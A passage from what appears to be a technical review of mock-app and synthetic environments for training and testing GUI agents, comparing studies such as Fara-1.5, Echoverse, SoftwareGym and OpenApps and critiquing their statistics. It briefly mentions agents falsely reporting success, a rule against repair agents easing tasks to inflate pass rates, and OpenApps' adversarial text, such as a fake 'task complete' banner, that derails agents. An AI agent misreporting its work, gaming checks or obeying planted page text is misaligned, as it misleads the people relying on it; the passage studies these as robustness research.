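where v is 1 if the program check passes and 0 otherwise, ℓ shrinks from 1 to 0.5 as the agent's output gets very long, n counts badly formatted steps, and f is 1 if the agent wrongly reports success. The factor m is 2 if the agent called at least one tool and 1 if it didn't. A purchase made entirely by tapping therefore earned half as much as one that included a tool call, which is a poor lesson for tests where the agent has only the screen.

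Yan and colleagues also checked whether their training instructions resembled the test instructions. They turned each instruction into a vector, so that similar sentences point in similar directions, and recorded each training instruction's highest cosine similarity to any instruction in a benchmark (1 means the same direction). No training instruction matched a test instruction word for word or scored above 0.9. The share scoring above 0.7 was 1.11% against AndroidWorld and 0.39% against MobileWorld. Among the reinforcement learning tasks, 6.1% scored above 0.7 against the team's own benchmark.

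These percentages don't rule out substantial overlap between the training and test tasks. The 1.11% amounts to 86 instructions, and AndroidWorld has only 116 task templates. If those 86 were spread across the benchmark, most of its tasks could have a close match in the training data. The share of test tasks with such a match would be more informative. The check also compares instructions, not apps, and the emulated phones included the same recipe, expense and calendar apps that AndroidWorld tests. The check did not cover SPA-Bench.

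Yan and colleagues did test unseen apps in a separate experiment. They kept the training data at 2,000 trajectories from emulated phones and varied the number of apps from 15 to 53. As the number of apps increased, success on AndroidWorld tasks rose from 60.7% to 67.5% in unseen apps but fell from 73.7% to 71.4% in the original 15. Training on more apps helped on unseen apps, as in PhoneWorld, but this experiment used real apps rather than copies.

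### Gains inside and outside the mock apps

The table gives gains in percentage points. The baseline is the same model before the training described, except in the second and third rows. In the second row, it is an agent fine-tuned only on AndroidWorld steps. In the third, it is an agent that had the same fine-tuning on real and mock apps as the tested agent but did all its reinforcement learning in real apps.

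| System and training | Own mock apps | AndroidWorld | Physical phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhoneWorld, mock data only | +59.1 | about 0 | – |
| PhoneWorld, 10,000 mock steps in place of AndroidWorld steps | +52.5 | +14.7 | – |
| PhoneWorld, half of the practice moved from real to mock apps | – | +6.0 | +4.7 |
| Trace2World, mock apps only | +20.2 | +5.4 | +16.3 |
| OpenMobile-2, 9B, mock and emulated | +31.2 | +19.7 | +23.4 |
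| OpenMobile-2, 27B, mock and emulated | +10.7 | +12.8 | +27.7 |

Gains on a system's own mock apps poorly predict gains elsewhere. The largest mock-app gain, 59.1 points, came with no improvement on AndroidWorld, and the smallest came with the largest improvement on physical phones. The phone columns aren't directly comparable, because Trace2World tested apps whose mock copies the agent had seen in training and SPA-Bench has its own tasks.

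Only the first and fourth rows show the effect of mock apps alone. Trace2World's agent kept most of its gain on the original versions of its training apps, but on AndroidWorld, whose apps are mainly simple English-language utilities, it gained about a quarter as much as on its own benchmark. PhoneWorld's agent gained nothing on AndroidWorld. The two projects differ in how accurate their copies were and in how they trained their agents. PhoneWorld's agent imitated recorded successes, while Trace2World's learned by trial and error. Their starting scores also differ, as the same Qwen3.5-9B model, before this training, scored about 46% on AndroidWorld in one team's set-up and 57.8% in the other's.

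No team has yet taken an agent trained only in mock apps and tested it on physical phones with apps it has never seen in any form. Wang, Zhou and colleagues are the closest to being able to do this. They kept ten apps out of training but tested their agent only on mock copies of them, and they list testing on those apps on phones as a next step.

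## Fara-1.5, Echoverse and SoftwareGym: more environments, more data or deeper environments

In *PhoneWorld*, 10,000 training steps from 34 mock apps gave better results than 10,000 steps from five, and *OpenMobile-2* found that spreading the same number of trajectories over more apps helped on unseen ones. Results like these support the popular view that agents learn to handle unfamiliar interfaces more from diverse environments than from large amounts of data. But "diverse" can mean several things, so a team that has built one mock calendar and has money left still has to decide which kind of diversity to add.

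| What the team adds | Example |
|---|---|
| Apps | A bank's website beside the calendar |
| Tasks per app | More requests in the same calendar, such as moving a meeting or inviting a guest |
| Interface variants | A second calendar with the same functions but other menus and another date picker |
| Data | The same request in a calendar with different or more crowded appointments |
| Depth | Functions that affect each other, so that cancelling a meeting also clears the guests' calendars |

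Most learning curves don't separate the effects of more environments, more data and deeper environments. *AutoWebWorld* counted training steps, and GUI-GENESIS added one new app with every new task. Three projects from 2026, two of them from Microsoft, take clearer positions on which kind of growth matters, and an Apple study varied several kinds separately.

### Fara-1.5: a claim about diversity

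Fara-1.5 is a family of open browser agents that Microsoft released in June 2026. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) state in *Fara-1.5* that environment diversity matters more than data volume, and that extra trajectories in the same environments can't replace it.

Most of the variety in their own training data comes from the live web. About 60% of the training examples are steps from live websites, 12.8% come from synthetic environments, and 12.5% come from filling in forms and talking to a simulated user. The rest are mostly single-screen exercises, such as finding a button. For the live sites, a language model writes tasks of varying length, wording and difficulty, and GPT-5.4 attempts them. Three automatic checks then remove any trajectory that is wrong or wasteful, or that takes an irreversible step without permission.

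There are only six synthetic environments: email, calendar, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, a marketplace and scheduling. They cover work that an agent can't safely practise on real accounts. To build one, people record themselves using a real service, and a coding agent writes a copy with its own database. Reviewers then report faults to the coding agent, usually for three to five rounds. The team says it favoured depth in these six, with realistic data and tasks that depend on how the app stores that data.

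Awadallah and colleagues cite the papers CUA-Gym and Gym-Anything for the claim about diversity. No experiment in their main text compares many environments with few while holding the amount of data fixed. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against 34.1% for its predecessor, but the base model, the teacher and the checks all changed along with the environments.

The closest they come to a test is a transfer experiment. They built replicas of four WebVoyager sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and trained Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from them. A control model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, enough to learn how to operate the harness. On the live versions of the four sites, the control scored 73.4% and the model also trained on the replicas scored 83.4%. The per-site scores are consistent with a test of 150 tasks, so the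 gain is 15 tasks, about twice its standard error.

This is good evidence that models learn something useful about real sites by training on replicas of them. It can't settle the question of diversity, because the model trained on the replicas had data that was both more plentiful and more relevant. A second control, with the same number of extra steps from other sites, would have shown how much of the gain came from practising on copies of the test sites.

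Awadallah and colleagues also tested new tasks in the six synthetic environments. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 71.8%, close to its teacher's 79.4%, while its predecessor, trained only on the open web, averaged 18.8%. Training on hundreds of varied live sites evidently did not prepare the older model for email and calendars behind a login. Diversity among public websites may therefore help little with private ones, although the models also differ in other ways.

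### Echoverse: repairing the environments already built

A month later, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, an overlapping Microsoft team, argued in *Echoverse* that gains come more from repeatedly improving existing environments than from adding new ones. Fara-1.5 had used early versions of the Echoverse environments.

Echoverse has ten full applications, including a bank, a health-records system and a lodging marketplace called EchoStay. Two more environments each focus on a single interface control. Coding agents build each application from a few hand-written scenarios and test it against a list of required functions. The application advances once at least 95% of those functions work. Other agents write tasks from the records in its database, then operate the interface and read the source code to check that each task is possible.

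GPT-5.4 then attempts the tasks. For a task that changes data, the system compares the database before and after the attempt, and a language model judges whether the difference matches the intended change. For a question, the same kind of judge compares the agent's answer with a value read from the database. The judge does not receive the agent's own account of what it did. The successful attempts, 21,009 trajectories in all, become training data for Qwen3.5-9B.

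The loop begins when the team runs a model in these environments and finds tasks it fails. The model may have made a mistake, but a broken button, an impossible task or a faulty check would also give a score of zero. Agents sort the failures by cause and repair the faults that affect the most tasks. They undo a repair if it breaks something else, and they are not allowed to make a task easier just to raise the pass rate. Only failures on working tasks determine what the model practises next. The team then generates new trajectories in the repaired environment and retrains the model.

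In EchoStay, an agent couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests, so its bookings kept the default number and failed. A person would hardly notice the problem. Fixing the control raised an agent's success rate on these bookings from 48% to 78%. In EchoForum, a discussion site, repairing the pages and making them load faster raised the number of tasks solved in one group of 37 from 0 to 36.

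After two rounds of the loop on EchoStay, the score of a model trained on its data rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. This is the main evidence that repair helps the model, but the comparison isn't controlled. Pandya and colleagues tested each round's model in that round's version of EchoStay, on the tasks that version could support, so the second model faced a different and less broken test. They argue that the environment, tasks and checks can't be separated because a repair makes new tasks possible, but they could still have run both models on the same tasks in the repaired version, or on a live booking site.

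Trace2World made that kind of comparison for phone apps, and its more accurate copies produced the larger gain on real phones. This supports Echoverse's position better than the EchoStay result does.

The model trained on all twelve environments scored 37.6% on EchoStay, about the same as the model trained on EchoStay alone. Training on the other eleven environments therefore didn't help there, assuming both scores come from the same test. They appear to, since the GPT-5.4 reference score is 50.4% in both cases.

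### Deep against shallow

Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep when it supports every workflow its tasks need, from start to finish, and each workflow leaves a result that a program can check. A booking site can have hundreds of pages and still be shallow if it has no way to set the number of guests.

They compared shallow and deep environments on two live sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. For each site, they built a shallow environment with short, self-contained tasks and a deep one in which early steps affect later ones. The amounts of training data were similar but not matched trajectory for trajectory.

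| Training | Allrecipes (live) | Hugging Face (live) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow environments | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| Deep environments | 85.0% | 65.0% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that training in shallow environments can be worse than no training. This rests on the Allrecipes result, where the scores fit a test of 40 tasks, so the agent solved two fewer tasks after shallow training, a difference that chance could easily produce. The advantage of deep over shallow environments is better supported. It is about ten tasks out of 77 on Allrecipes and Hugging Face together, though two separate runs would need to differ by about 11 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The agent also got stuck less often with deep training, using up its limit of 100 actions on 9 of the 37 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15.

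The replica test in *Fara-1.5* included the same two sites and gave similar gains, of 5 points on Allrecipes and 13.5 on Hugging Face. Those replicas were also deep, but the test didn't compare them with shallow ones.

### One control in many forms

The two smaller Echoverse environments test interface variants. One shows six types of date picker in 100 page designs, and the other shows 20 types of filter panel in 200 designs. The team trained models on date pickers, filter panels or both, then tested them on ten types of date picker and nine types of filter panel that appear only in the tests.

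| Training | Unseen date pickers | Unseen filter panels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers only | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filter panels only | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

Pandya and colleagues read the gains on unseen types as a sign that the models learned a rule rather than a layout. But practice on filter panels alone added 16.7 points on date pickers, nearly as much as the 20 points from practice on date pickers, so most of the date-picker gain can't come from seeing many kinds of date picker. The models may have learned more general habits, such as checking a value before submitting a form. To isolate the effect of the variants, the team would need to train another model on the same number of tasks with just one design.

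On Online-Mind2Web's live sites, the model trained on both controls rose from 29.5% to 34.3%. If the test used all 300 tasks, the gain is about 14 tasks, which could be due to chance.

### Does Echoverse favour more environments?

Echoverse emphasises improving existing environments, but one of its experiments seems to favour adding new ones. Pandya and colleagues first trained models on different amounts of data from the same twelve environments. As the data grew from 6,400 to about 20,000 trajectories, the score on the team's own tasks kept rising, but scores on live sites levelled off, moving from 54.8% to 55.6% on WebVoyager and from 40.1% to 37.2% on Online-Mind2Web.

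They then varied the number of environments, from two to twelve according to Microsoft's *Echoverse* blog post. Scores rose on the team's own tasks and on WebVoyager, where the score was highest with all twelve. The team concludes that generalisation depends more on diversity than on volume.

The report doesn't state whether the total number of trajectories stayed the same as the team added environments. If each new environment brought its own data, the second experiment increased the amount of data as well as its diversity. EchoMail and EchoCalendar together supply 8,591 trajectories, while EchoCare and EchoStay supply 1,460. Every score was still rising steeply when there were few trajectories, so a mix of two small environments might have done badly only because it had too little data.

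The gains could also be due to chance. If the team used all 643 WebVoyager tasks, two separate runs scoring around 50% would need to differ by about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. The total gain from the base model to the fully trained one was 4.7 points, from 50.9% to 55.6%. The gains between intermediate steps were smaller still, so the shape of either curve is hard to trust.

The gains are much clearer inside Echoverse, where the average across 14 test sets, mostly new tasks in familiar environments, rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.4 averaged 80.7%. On live sites the gains were 3 to 8 points, depending on the benchmark and the browser service. Pandya and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because they mostly built private services while the live benchmarks use public ones. They note in support that adding EchoForge, a code-hosting environment, to an earlier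 mix raised the score on the live GitHub site from 58.5% to 63.4%, which would be two more successes on a test of 41 tasks.

### SoftwareGym: many versions of the same kind of program

In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built variety into the interface from the start by generating 182 desktop applications in twelve categories, such as spreadsheets, mail programs and video players.

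For each category, a model writes one specification of what the program must do. Another model then designs several versions with the same functions. Any two versions must differ in at least two of four respects: how the user navigates, how the window is divided, how items are displayed and where the action buttons are. One music player might have a sidebar and a list of songs, and another might have tabs and a grid of album covers.

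To check that the designs really differ, the system strips out text, colours and fonts and represents each design as a tree of windows, panels and controls. The distance between designs i and j is

dᵢⱼ = min(1, TED(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) / max(|Tᵢ|, |Tⱼ|)),

where TED is the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other, and |T| is the number of nodes in a tree. If the trees have 40 and 50 nodes and the conversion takes 35 changes, the distance is 0.7. When any two designs are closer than 0.6, the system redraws the one that is least distinct from the rest.

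Coding agents then build each design, and another agent tests the program with mouse and keyboard. Its reports guide up to two rounds of repair. The average share of tests passed rose from 54.9% to 91.5%. In a separate comparison of 36 programs, repairs guided by these tests raised the pass rate from 50.4% to 83.1%, while repairs based only on reading the code resulted in a rate of 48.8%. Echoverse also relies on the principle that agents have to use a program to find its faults. In a sample of 20 programs, building one cost about $71 and took four hours on average.

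Qwen3.5-9B learned only from trajectories in these programs. The main test used 244 OSWorld tasks and measured Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The score rose from 41.39% to 56.97%, or from 101 tasks to 139. The average score of a single attempt also rose, from 28.4% to 46.8%, so the gain doesn't depend on allowing three attempts.

The OSWorld programs were unseen, but most were of familiar kinds. OSWorld includes a browser, a spreadsheet, a mail program and an image editor, and 121 of the 182 generated programs belong to the categories it tests. Jin and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difference when they call the benchmark strictly out-of-domain.

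They also compared sources of training data, using 3,715 trajectories from each.

| Training data | OSWorld, Pass@3 | OSWorld, average attempt | SoftwareGym's own test, Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4% | 28.4% | 25.8% |
| Generated programs | 57.0% | 46.8% | 40.0% |
| OSWorld's own programs | 61.5% | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| Both, with twice the data | 58.6% | 47.1% | 47.5% |

Training in generated programs worked nearly as well on OSWorld as training in the programs being tested. The per-attempt difference was 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs of one model. Combining the two sources doubled the data and widened the range of programs. This improved results on SoftwareGym's own test but not on OSWorld, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of extra data.

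Pass@3 rose by about 30 points in Chrome, the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code, but by only 4 points in LibreOffice's spreadsheet and presentation programs. Practice in OSWorld's own programs added 17 and 19 points in those two. Generated versions of these programs may be the most likely to be too shallow, because a spreadsheet has many functions that depend on each other. Jin and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

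Their diversity ablation tested only the designs. With the full design process, ten designs per category scored an average of 83.6 out of 100 for structural difference. When the model was told only that the designs should differ, the average was 4.9, and every category contained at least two designs with the same layout tree. This suggests that a language model needs firm instructions to produce different interfaces. But the team never built programs from the near-identical designs or trained an agent on them, so the improvement on OSWorld might come from the variety of layouts, the twelve kinds of program or simply the 3,715 good trajectories.

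### Apps, tasks and data varied separately

The most systematic evidence comes from agents that don't use screens. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models at Apple on generated apps. Their agents write code that calls an app's programming interface, the set of functions it offers to other programs, so the results can't show whether varied layouts help.

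The team controlled four quantities: the number of apps (A), the number of task instructions per app (T), the number of different databases for each instruction (S) and the amount of irrelevant data in each database (D). In a shopping app, raising S repeats "buy a red mug" with other products and customers, and raising D adds more products to search through. The number of training tasks is

N = A · T · S.

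D doesn't change N, since it only makes each task more cluttered.

For a fixed total of N tasks, using more apps means fewer tasks in each, so 512 tasks could be 8 apps with 64 tasks each or 64 apps with 8. In tests of the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best for totals from 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 upwards. Szot and colleagues suggest that a small model with little data learns faster when it sees the same functions repeatedly. Even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of a typical app's functions, so the smaller sets of apps hadn't run out of new material at larger totals.

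Data followed the same pattern. One database per instruction was best for small budgets, two for budgets between 512 and 4,096 tasks, and four beyond that. Adding irrelevant data also helped most at large budgets.

Szot and colleagues summarise the results in a formula for the predicted score:

P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν,

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling, which rises with apps, databases and clutter. The second describes how close the model gets to that ceiling as it practises more instructions in each app. When T is small, spreading tasks over more apps costs a lot in the second factor. When T is large, the second factor has nearly levelled off, and only the first leaves much room for improvement.

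In the formula, doubling the number of apps, the databases per instruction or the amount of clutter has the same effect on the ceiling. This is because the team chose a form with a single constant for all three, which may not be interchangeable in practice. The formula still predicted the results of larger training runs well, with an average error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks.

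As a direct test, the team trained on two sets of 32,768 tasks each. The first had 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each. The second had 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and more clutter. On the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across nine apps, training on the second, more varied set instead of the first raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 38.4% to 45.0% and the 9-billion model's from 53.0% to 56.2%. The 27-billion model's scores differed by only 0.3 points.

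Training for four epochs on all 458,752 tasks, which came from the same 64 apps, raised the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models by another 21 points each, to 66.4% and 77.0%. The longer training explains part of the gain, but the gain is still hard to reconcile with the view that extra data in the same environments has little value.

The apps in this study are also less varied than their number suggests. Szot and colleagues divided them equally among eight categories, such as shopping, music and finance. Going from 8 apps to 64 therefore means going from one app per category to eight, which in SoftwareGym's terms is closer to adding versions of the same kind of program than to adding new kinds.

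### Do the two Microsoft positions conflict?

*Fara-1.5* and *Echoverse* mostly answer different questions. *Fara-1.5* compares adding new environments with collecting more trajectories in old ones, while *Echoverse* compares adding new environments with repairing old ones. Each paper also supports the other's point. *Fara-1.5* states that shallow environments add little however many trajectories they supply, and *Echoverse* finds that new environments help after extra trajectories have stopped helping.

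The two reports still disagree about where a team should spend its next month of work, and neither has an experiment that compares the two options. Pandya and colleagues suggest that new environments add variety only if they are deep enough, and otherwise add noise. If that's right, a team should repair its apps until agents can complete the tasks in them before it builds more. That order is plausible, because an agent can't learn a workflow that it can't finish, and in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* the search completed fewer than half of the tasks on unrepaired sites. But it's still a guess that such a depth threshold exists, because Echoverse tested only one shallow and one deep environment per site.

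The Apple results are another reason to delay adding apps, because with little data, a few apps with many tasks each worked better than many apps with few tasks each. In screen-based tasks, *OpenMobile-2* found that adding apps raised scores in unseen apps but slightly lowered them in the original ones. A company that needs an agent for one booking system should probably repair and extend its copy of that system, while a company building a general assistant has more reason to add apps.

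A clean experiment would vary the choice of apps and their quality independently. One set could contain twelve kinds of app, another the same twelve kinds in four versions each, and a third 48 different kinds. Researchers would build each set with and without repairs and train the same model on each of the six results. They would have to match the runs by number of training steps rather than trajectories, because an EchoStay booking averages 34 actions and a filter task fewer than five. The teacher, harness and mix of task difficulty would also have to stay the same. They should repeat the draw of apps several times, since a lucky choice could decide the result.

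Every model has to take the same test, on apps that none of them trained on. WebGym's test, with 1,167 tasks, each on a different live site, could detect differences of about 4 points between two runs. The drawback of testing on live sites is that a model has to judge the results instead of program checks.

A comparison at equal numbers of steps would show which data are more useful for training. A team choosing what to build also needs a comparison at equal cost, since $7,000 pays for about 100 SoftwareGym programs or 3,600 InfiniteWeb sites.

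## OpenApps: varying one app's appearance and content

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) changes a single app and tests the same agent on every version, which shows how much the agent depends on details that shouldn't matter. All ten authors work at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, and some also belong to New York University or Brown University.

### One task in eight versions

OpenApps has six small browser apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a code editor and a shop. Researchers can make new versions of an app by editing a text file that sets its colours, fonts and contents. The fifteen tasks are short, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or forwarding a message. A program compares the apps' whole stored state with the target state and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so an agent that adds the milk but also deletes another item fails.

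| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Default | Nothing (light theme, English text) |
| Dark theme | Dark colours |
| Black and white | No other colours |
| Challenging font | Brush Script, which imitates handwriting |
| German | Contents in German |
| Long descriptions | Much more text in each app |
| Misleading descriptions | Text written to mislead |
| Adversarial descriptions | Text written to derail the agent |

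The paper's eight variations include the default, so there are seven changes. Suppose the task is to mark "Answer emails" as done. In the dark version, the list and buttons are the same but in darker colours. In the adversarial version, the colours are normal, but the page may show a banner with the false message that the task is complete, and an agent that acts on it will stop too early.

Ullrich and colleagues made each change in all six apps at once and ran more than 10,000 attempts. They count seven agents but list six models in their tables, possibly because GPT-4o ran both with and without the accessibility tree in some extra tests. UI-TARS received only screenshots, while the other models also received the tree.

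### Two kinds of spread

An agent's results can vary for two reasons. It may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next in exactly the same app, or it may do well in one version and badly in another. To separate the two, Ullrich and colleagues compute two standard deviations for each task:

- fixed-app spread = std(R_v), where R_v is the list of rewards from repeated runs in version v,
- overall spread = std(R₁, R₂, …), taken over the runs in all versions together.

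They then divide the first by the second. A ratio near 1 means the version hardly matters, and a ratio near 0 means nearly all the variation comes from the version.

Here is an invented example. Two agents attempt the same task ten times in each of four versions.

| Invented data | Default | Script font | German | Dark | Average success | Mean fixed-app spread | Overall spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
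| Agent A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Agent B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If a share p of attempts succeeds, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), so 8 out of 10 gives 0.4 and 10 out of 10 gives 0. The two agents have the same average and overall spread, and only the ratio differs. Testing only the default version would make Agent B look perfect, but it would fail four times out of five for a user with a dark theme.

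For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the overall spread was often more than twice the fixed-app spread. Some difference is bound to appear because, with equal numbers of runs, the overall variance equals the average variance within versions plus the variance between the versions' success rates. But a factor of two is large.

### Results by agent and version

The table gives average success over all fifteen tasks, in per cent.

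| Agent | Default | Dark | Black and white | Script font | German | Long | Misleading | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 | 12 | 29 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
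| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The abstract gives a much larger swing for Kimi-VL, from 63% to 4%, because Ullrich and colleagues first removed every task that the agent never completed in any version. Such tasks add a zero to every version's average, so removing them scales up the averages and the gaps between them. The two sets of figures are consistent if Kimi-VL completed about seven of the fifteen tasks at least once. The filtered figures are a reasonable measure of how steady an agent is on tasks it can do, but they make the swing look twice as large in percentage points.

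The two strongest agents scored fairly steadily across the eight versions. GPT-4o's range of 6 points is about what chance would produce, and much of Claude's 13-point range may also be chance. Scores on single tasks varied much more. Claude forwarded a message in 20% of attempts with the dark theme and in 100% with long descriptions, while GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 43% on the same task. Part of this swing is probably chance too. Ullrich and colleagues chose this task because it had the largest swing, and scores such as 33.33% and 75% suggest only a handful of attempts per version.

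No single change lowered every agent's score. German text raised Claude's score by 7 points and cut Kimi-VL's from 21% to 2%. Kimi-VL opened the requested page in 93% of attempts in the default version but in none with German text. Qwen2.5-VL did best with the misleading descriptions, partly because its success rate on the same page-opening task rose from 6% to 100%. Ullrich and colleagues don't explain this increase.

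The largest single drop was UI-TARS's fall from 41% to 5% in the dark theme, which OpenApps suggests may be due to lower contrast. In a separate test of screen resolution, UI-TARS scored 69% in the default version and 6% in the dark one at 1920 × 1080 pixels, but 63% and 61% at 1280 × 720. (These scores are higher than those in the table above, probably because tasks that were never solved are left out.) The dark theme was a problem at only one of the resolutions tested, so low contrast can't be the whole cause.

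### Loops, wrong apps and invented actions

Ullrich and colleagues also counted three kinds of bad behaviour. The first is looping, in which an agent repeats a sequence of actions. Failed attempts averaged 1.5 loops and successful ones 0.2. UI-TARS averaged 1.2 loops per attempt in the default version and 2.2 in the dark theme.

Some agents also opened apps that had nothing to do with the task. Qwen2.5-VL did this in 3% of attempts in the default version, 40% with long descriptions and 45% with adversarial ones. UI-TARS's rate rose from 5% to 50% in the dark theme. Claude never did this, and GPT-4o did so only with German text, in 6% of attempts.

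The third kind is an action that doesn't exist or makes no sense. When asked to delete "water plants" from the to-do list, LLaVA used a made-up "remove item" command. Kimi-VL's invalid actions rose from 0.01 per attempt in the default version to 0.21 with adversarial text. UI-TARS had by far the highest rates, from 0.7 in the dark theme to 2.6 with adversarial text, but many of its invalid actions were commands such as "finished" and "wait". These look like commands from the format UI-TARS was trained on, which the test's browser interface didn't accept, so part of what the paper calls hallucination is probably a mismatch between command formats.

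### What the test can say about real apps

The task, the data it needs and the success check stay the same across app versions, so a large, repeatable change in success must come from the version. Tests on live websites can't isolate the cause this way.

The apps are simple, and D'Oro and colleagues rate OpenApps as only partly realistic. They also note that no automatic check confirms that every version of a task is possible. The tasks take only a few steps. Ullrich and colleagues wrote ten longer tasks but report results for them only in the default version, so it's unclear whether a dark theme that slightly hurts an agent's performance on a short task would hurt it more on a long one.

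The overall spread also depends on which changes the designers chose, and some, such as setting a calendar in Brush Script, are rare in real apps. Ullrich and colleagues separately tested three of the most popular web fonts, three popular colour palettes and three languages on tasks that add an item to the to-do list. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree succeeded every time, as did UI-TARS except with the font Roboto, where it scored 33%. This was a small test, but it suggests that ordinary design choices may cause less trouble than the main results imply.

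Content can vary in ways the designers didn't include. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) compares benchmarks by whether a user's own records shape what the app shows, which matters for an app such as a calendar with ten years of entries.

In OpenApps, the agent also presses the same buttons in the same order whatever the colours or language, as in UI-Simulator's shuffled-layout test. A real redesign may move a function to another menu, and a competitor's app may not have it.

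*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) swaps one control at a time on six mock Russian websites. In one version of a train-booking task, the agent can set the date with a single click in a pop-up calendar. In another, it must type the date in the right format. The instruction and the success check are identical, so the difference in success would measure how much the control matters. But the leaderboard doesn't separate the original tasks from the variants, so Emelyanov and colleagues haven't yet reported that difference.

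### Newer agents, and older designs

The models in the OpenApps test are several generations old. In the closest repeat with newer models, D'Oro and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in DigiWorld's 15 Android apps in April 2026. They compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one respect and averaged the absolute change in success. Claude's success changed by an average of 19 points with new task details, 17 with different app data, 16 with another visual theme and 14 with another starting screen. Changing the theme moved its success by 5 points in one shopping app and 31 in a video app.

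These figures are partly noise. If an agent's true success rate were 50% in both set-ups and each had 20 runs, the scores would differ by about 13 points on average by chance. The chance difference would be much smaller on tasks that the agent nearly always or never completes. So newer agents still seem to be sensitive to appearance, but a typical change of theme probably shifts their success rate by less than 16 points.

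*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested single clicks by three 7-billion-parameter models, including UI-TARS-1.5, on saved copies of real web pages. Zooming the page out to 70% lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Restyling the page and shuffling its buttons changed the outcome of 15% of the clicks, but 378 got worse and 320 got better, so the average barely changed, as in the invented example above.

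*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) also varied the workflow. It used six versions each of a wiki, a news site and a shop, most modelled on a different era of web design, and kept the tasks and data fixed. Some early versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, and a recent one has pop-up advertisements. An 8-billion-parameter model that worked from screenshots with numbered elements scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the version. It scored between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the page's HTML instead, probably because the code changed less between versions than the appearance did.

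### Training on varied versions

Ullrich and colleagues propose using OpenApps to train agents, but they didn't train any. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* now includes instructions for running OpenApps in OpenEnv, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning environments from Meta's PyTorch team. The best evidence on whether training on varied versions of an app helps comes from other projects.

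Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B, which reads pages as text, on successful trajectories from one or more versions of their sites. The table gives success rates in per cent on test tasks in each version.

| Training versions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
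| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 alone barely helped on version 1 and roughly halved the score on version 5. The agent had learned habits that suited the old design but hurt its performance in a modern one. Training on the first five versions raised the score on the sixth, which the agent had not trained on, from 23.0% to 29.7%, or about seven more tasks out of 103. This is promising, but the agent trained on five versions also had about five times as many trajectories, which could explain the gain. Of the other two models, Llama-3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 26.2% on the sixth version, while a reasoning variant of Qwen-3 4B fell from 29.5% to 27.9%.

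Wang and colleagues had less success fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5 on up to 25,000 clicks on restyled, zoomed and shrunken pages. No mixture improved its accuracy on average, and larger amounts of this data lowered it. Fine-tuning on 25,000 clicks from real screenshots also lowered its accuracy, so the failure is more likely due to the training method than to the variation in the pages. They used LoRA, a low-compute technique that trained only 0.042% of the model's parameters.

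*DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) varied the contents, window positions, themes and screen resolutions of real Linux programs. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on 200,000 single-click examples raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 87.4% in a theme kept out of training, and from 78.6% to 90.1% in new scenes with familiar settings.

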